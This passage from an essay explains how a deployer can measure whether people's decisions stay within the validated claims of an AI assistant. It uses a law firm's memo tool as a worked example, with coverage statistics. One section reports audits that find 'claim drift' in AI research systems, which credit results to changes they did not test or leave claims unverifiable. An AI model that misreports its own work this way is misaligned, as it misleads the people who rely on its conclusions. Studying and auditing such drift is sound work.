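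| Told the client to refuse a settlement because the memo showed they would win | It predicts how the court will rule | Stronger |
| Used it to advise on a dismissal in Alberta | The assistant is reliable on Alberta law | Out of scope |

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, describes a claim partly by its strength and partly by its boundary, the setting in which it is supposed to hold. This distinction helps separate the last two labels. The lawyer who promised her client a win made a stronger claim than the record supports, while the one advising on Alberta law went outside the record's boundary. If a decision does both, the coders should note both but count it once, as out of scope.

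Li also recommends stating each supported claim next to a stronger one that the evidence doesn't support. For an AI model that predicts molecular structure, the pair might be "the model supports this structure" and "experiments have proved what the molecule does". The law firm could pair "the reviewed memo probably cites the controlling cases" with "the client will win". Both coders and lawyers would then see the most likely mistake.

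### A worked example with 300 decisions

Suppose a large firm with the same record samples 300 decisions from several thousand, with at most one from each client's file. The coders find that 210 fit the validated claim, 54 are on topic but rest on a stronger claim, and 36 are out of scope.

| What happened | Decisions | Hard to reverse | What the firm might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision fit the validated claim | 210 | 20 | Nothing |
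| The lawyer skipped the review | 30 | 0 | Lock the memo until someone has opened each source |
| The lawyer treated the memo as a forecast of the ruling | 24 | 24 | Train lawyers with real examples |
| The request concerned reasonable notice | 28 | 6 | Block these requests |
| The request concerned another province | 8 | 0 | Test the assistant on that province's law |

If the firm counts topics, 264 of the 300 decisions concern termination clauses in Ontario, so its coverage is 88%. If it counts claims, only 210 decisions fit, so its coverage is 70%. The 95% interval for that figure is

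0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 300) = 0.70 ± 0.05,

or about 65% to 75%. The difference between the two counts comes entirely from the 54 decisions in which a lawyer asked an approved question and concluded too much from the answer.

The responses differ because the problems have different causes. In the firm's test, 19% of termination-clause drafts were defective before review, so skipping the review is serious. Locking the memo should work better than a reminder, because written cautions had little effect on decisions in the bail experiment. The firm already has evidence against the reasonable-notice requests, since 9% of those memos were still defective after review. It has no evidence about other provinces, so a test makes more sense than a permanent ban.

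Some of these decisions matter more than others. Suppose 50 of the 300 were hard to reverse, for instance because a client had rejected a settlement offer, and only 20 of those 50 fit the validated claim. If the firm counts each hard-to-reverse decision five times, its coverage falls to

(190 + 5 × 20) ÷ (250 + 5 × 50) = 58%.

If the firm counts each hard-to-reverse decision ten times, coverage falls to 52%. The choice of weight is a judgment, so the firm should make it before seeing the results. It should also report the hard-to-reverse decisions separately, because "only 40% of our most serious decisions fit the evidence" is easier to understand than a weighted score. With only 50 such decisions in the sample, the true share could be roughly 27% to 54%, so the firm might deliberately sample more of them next time.

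The coders will sometimes disagree. Two people who assigned the three labels at random in these proportions would still agree on 54% of decisions, because 0.70² + 0.18² + 0.12² = 0.54. If the real coders agree on 85%, their agreement is about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. This fraction is called Cohen's kappa. A low kappa would suggest that the record is too vague to apply.

They also need a fourth label for decisions they cannot classify. Suppose the files for 30 of the 210 decisions don't show what the lawyer relied on. Coverage could then be anywhere from 60% to 70%, even before allowing for sampling error. The firm shouldn't quietly replace those decisions with better-documented ones, because lawyers who keep poor files may also be the ones who skip the review.

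A large firm could manage this work. It would take about 100 hours, plus 50 hours of the interviewed lawyers' time, assuming ten minutes per interview and five minutes per decision for each coder. A second sample of 300 would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in coverage from 70% to 80%. A small firm could sample 50 decisions and accept a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which would be enough to discover that its 88% figure was much too high.

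### Testing Domain Coverage

Domain Coverage is the part of Verification Coverage that concerns how people use a system. Konrad and colleagues define it as the fraction of real use that falls inside the authorised domain, and suggest measuring it by the share of logged queries inside the declared scope. They don't say how large that share must be to score 1.

In the law firm's case, the measure would be 88% if every decision took the same number of queries, but it could easily be higher. If an on-topic decision took five queries on average and an out-of-scope one took two, the log would contain 1,320 on-topic queries and 72 others, and the measure would be 95%. The firm would score higher only because its lawyers asked more follow-up questions about termination clauses.

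Even a perfect count of topics supplies only the first factor in

P(within the claim) = P(on topic) × P(within the claim | on topic).

For the firm, this is 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.70. The firm can get the 0.88 from its query log, but it has to reconstruct the claims users acted on to get the 0.80. The employer whose Domain Coverage score was based on 97% of its queries being about warehouse applicants would still have 97% if managers took every applicant's low score as proof of laziness. Osorio's arrest would also count as inside the domain.

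Low coverage by topic is much more informative than high coverage. Every decision within the validated claim is also on topic, so coverage by claim can't exceed coverage by topic when both count the same decisions. If only 60% of decisions were on topic, the firm would know without any interviews that at least 40% went beyond its record.

Counting topics also takes little enough effort to do every day, unlike interviewing lawyers. The firm could therefore check the query log daily for warning signs and reconstruct claims twice a year. Between reconstructions, it could multiply the latest topic share by 0.80 for a rough estimate, as long as it has no reason to think that lawyers have started reading the memos differently. Konrad and colleagues could make their measure much stronger by asking deployers to declare their scope as a list of claims.

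### What developers' usage studies can tell a deployer

Developers already publish studies of what people do with their models, and they have far more data than any deployer. Anthropic's Economic Index is among the most detailed. Its June 2026 edition sorted conversations into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced (Anthropic, 2026). In the chat and Cowork products, 17% of conversations mainly produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, and 11% guidance.

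"Document" is a poor indicator of what the user concluded. A lawyer might check every line of a memo or forward it unread, and the output would be a document either way. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided by itself, which is closer to reliance. The typical chat that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical session that produced one in Anthropic's coding tool had a single human prompt. But someone who sends one prompt may edit the result heavily in another program, and Anthropic's data would not include those edits.

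Anthropic acknowledges that usage data carry limited information, and for this edition it linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. The results show how easily a session's topic can mislead. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, apparently because managers mostly use Claude for other things. Most of the questions concerned people's work and job prospects, so the answers don't show what anyone took a particular output to mean. But a deployer could borrow the design by sending a two-question survey after randomly selected sessions.

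An outside study came closer to the claim users act on. In spring 2026 Anthropic (2026) let three research groups analyse roughly 250,000 conversations through its privacy-preserving tool. A Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it word for word. That is moderately reassuring, although someone can rewrite a memo without checking any of the cases in it.

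To protect privacy, the tool has Claude answer the researchers' questions about each conversation and shows the researchers only the resulting categories and percentages. Nobody can read the conversations behind a category, so errors are hard to catch. The researchers first tried their questions on public chats they could read. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

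OpenAI publishes similar data about ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, classifies messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, asking for something to be done, or expressing a view. It covers only accounts that individuals manage, so it excludes hospitals and law firms with enterprise accounts, and OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business uses.

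A deployer that looks only at where usage is heaviest could also miss the decisions with the largest effects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of how researchers use Claude, covering 207,049 sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in its coding tool, but the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

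### Logs, scope checks and audits of claim drift

A deployer's own logs at least cover the system's actual users. They can record every prompt and answer, and sometimes whether the user opened a source. But the user usually makes the decision elsewhere, in a letter, a meeting or another program. To connect the logs to those decisions, the law firm would have to attach a file number to each request from the start.

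Software can check some limits automatically. PAC Studio ML, a program that helps physicists estimate the electric and magnetic fields around atoms in a material, provides a model card with each trained model (Dang, Heiniger-Schell and Lupascu, 2026, *PAC Studio Machine Learning*). The card lists, among other things, the ranges of values used in training. When a physicist analyses a measurement, the program can compare the request with the card and warn if the request is outside the documented scope. If the program had to reconstruct an old model's card, it marks the card as unverified.

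This makes a model card far more useful than one nobody reads, but users can still claim too much from a result after their request passes the check. On simulated data, the program's estimates of one important frequency were off by an average of 30 MHz, in a model trained by default on frequencies from 20 to 180 MHz. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend using such an estimate only as a starting point for a conventional calculation. A physicist who published it as a final measurement would be acting on a stronger claim, and the program could not detect that.

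PAC Studio goes a little further than checking ranges, since it can also warn users about misinterpreting its uncertainty figures. These figures show how much the model's predictions vary, and Dang and colleagues caution against treating them as error bars. Other deployers could add similar warnings about the misreadings they already know of.

AI-run research is unusual in that claims can be compared directly with evidence, because the systems write their claims down. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and the sources, code or experiments behind it. For example, a system might propose an addition to a forecasting model, test a replacement for the whole model, and credit the result to the addition. Changing the plan isn't drift if the system updates its conclusion to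 match.

They audited four systems, including their own, XCIENTIST, and calculated

audit claim drift rate = (confirmed mismatches + unverifiable claims) ÷ all claims.

The two parts of the numerator, mismatches and unverifiable results, need separate attention because a low mismatch count can reflect missing evidence. Across three research tasks, one competing system, EvoScientist, had one confirmed mismatch in 111 checks, but another 56 checks were impossible because evidence was missing. When Wang and colleagues had an AI model search further for that evidence, eight of the 56 turned out to be mismatches. XCIENTIST had three mismatches and 26 unverifiable results in 362 checks, and the further search found one more mismatch. A law firm that finds few cases of overreach in badly kept files should be just as cautious about concluding that overreach is rare.

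These audits compare what a research system wrote with what it did. They don't cover what a reader does with the conclusion, such as starting a drug trial because of it. Most deployers' users never write down the claims they act on, so the deployer has to reconstruct them.

### Why compliance records may not measure performance

An organisation that keeps logs and reports incidents to comply with the law may hope to reuse these records as evidence of performance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of self-driving cars to explain why this can fail.

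California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when a car left self-driving mode. The state's motor vehicle department never intended the reports to be used to compare companies. Ranking companies by disengagements per mile could be misleading because they tested different vehicles on different roads, and a cautious company could look worse because its drivers took over more readily.

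The US road safety agency also collects reports of crashes involving self-driving systems. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, and several can describe the same crash. A company with a larger fleet will tend to report more crashes, and the reports don't include the miles driven, which are needed to adjust for this. Waymo's comparison of its crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers is better evidence, but it depends on matching the roads and conditions. Lin and colleagues also cite an estimate that showing a difference in rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

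They identify five ways data can fail to match a claim. Each could also affect a law firm that tried to judge its AI assistant from its complaints register.

| Mismatch | Self-driving cars | The law firm's complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | A disengagement isn't a measure of danger | A complaint isn't a measure of legal error |
| Exposure | More miles bring more crashes | More memos bring more complaints |
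| Domain | Companies drive on different roads | One office may take harder cases |
| Capture | Companies differ in how much they learn about a crash | Clients rarely notice a missing case |
| Governance | The company holds the best data and has a stake in the result | The partner who bought the assistant decides what counts as a complaint |

Suppose the firm received three complaints about 3,000 memos and announced that 99.9% were sound. Complaints can't establish a defect rate, because clients have no list of controlling authorities to check the memos against. The firm's scorers had found omitted cases only because two lawyers had made such a list in advance. The complaint register is still useful, because three complaints about the same fault would be a good reason to investigate.

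Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which starts from the claim and specifies what the data must contain to support it. They focus on claims that one system outperforms another, but the same approach applies to claims about a single system. They also recommend planning data collection before deployment, because a deployer that didn't count how often people used a system can't recover that number later. A deployer subject to the EU's log-keeping rule could add a file number and a decision code to each log entry at very little extra cost.

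### Objections to reconstructing people's reasons

People may not know why they decided something, and those who do may not admit it. For example, a lawyer who skipped the review has an obvious reason to say they did it. Deployers should start with what people did, such as which sources they opened and what they wrote to the client, and use interviews to fill gaps. The interviewer should ask what the lawyer thought the memo showed before anyone mentions what the record allows.

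Because coders record the weakest plausible claim and may believe a flattering account, most of their errors will be missed cases of overreach. The firm's 70% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

The closest evidence on whether such labels are reliable comes from Wang and colleagues. Their human reviewers re-examined 20 selected records from the audit of AI research and kept 14 of the automated labels. They changed five of the other six because they recovered missing records, and one because they read the claim differently. The sample is tiny, and a person's reasoning is harder to recover than a computer's files, but the result suggests that keeping better records may prevent more disputes than improving interviews.

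An experiment would be stronger than either. The firm could give lawyers a practice file with a memo that omits an important case. A lawyer who says she uses memos only as a starting point should find the case anyway. If most of the lawyers who say this miss it, their stated reasons don't describe how they work.

The second objection is that this requires watching people at work. Lawyers' prompts may contain clients' secrets, and staff who fear punishment will move to tools the firm can't monitor. The Stanford group found that consequential work came up most often when people wanted professional advice, especially about law or money, so the most informative conversations are also among the most private.

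Aggregated data would reduce the intrusion, but the coders couldn't check a label against the file, as Anthropic's outside researchers found. A small sample seems a better compromise. Reading 300 files twice a year exposes far less than monitoring every prompt, and the firm can tell staff in advance, use coders from outside their chain of command, remove names from the results and promise not to use the results for discipline. That promise would need an exception for serious misconduct, which the firm should state before the first interview.

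Finally, some use beyond the record is beneficial. The lawyers who asked about other provinces may have received excellent memos. "Out of scope" means only that the firm has no evidence for the claim, and a firm that treated out-of-scope use as an offence would never discover what else its assistant does well. Dang and colleagues sensibly treat a prediction outside their physics software's training range as an extrapolation, and say users should retrain the model or validate the result independently.

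The law firm can use its sample to decide what to validate next. Eight decisions in 300 would mean about 80 in 3,000, enough to justify a modest test. The firm should use new files for the test, because lawyers may have kept asking about other provinces only where the first few answers looked good. Until the test is finished, the lawyers could continue to use the assistant for search suggestions and do the rest of the research themselves.
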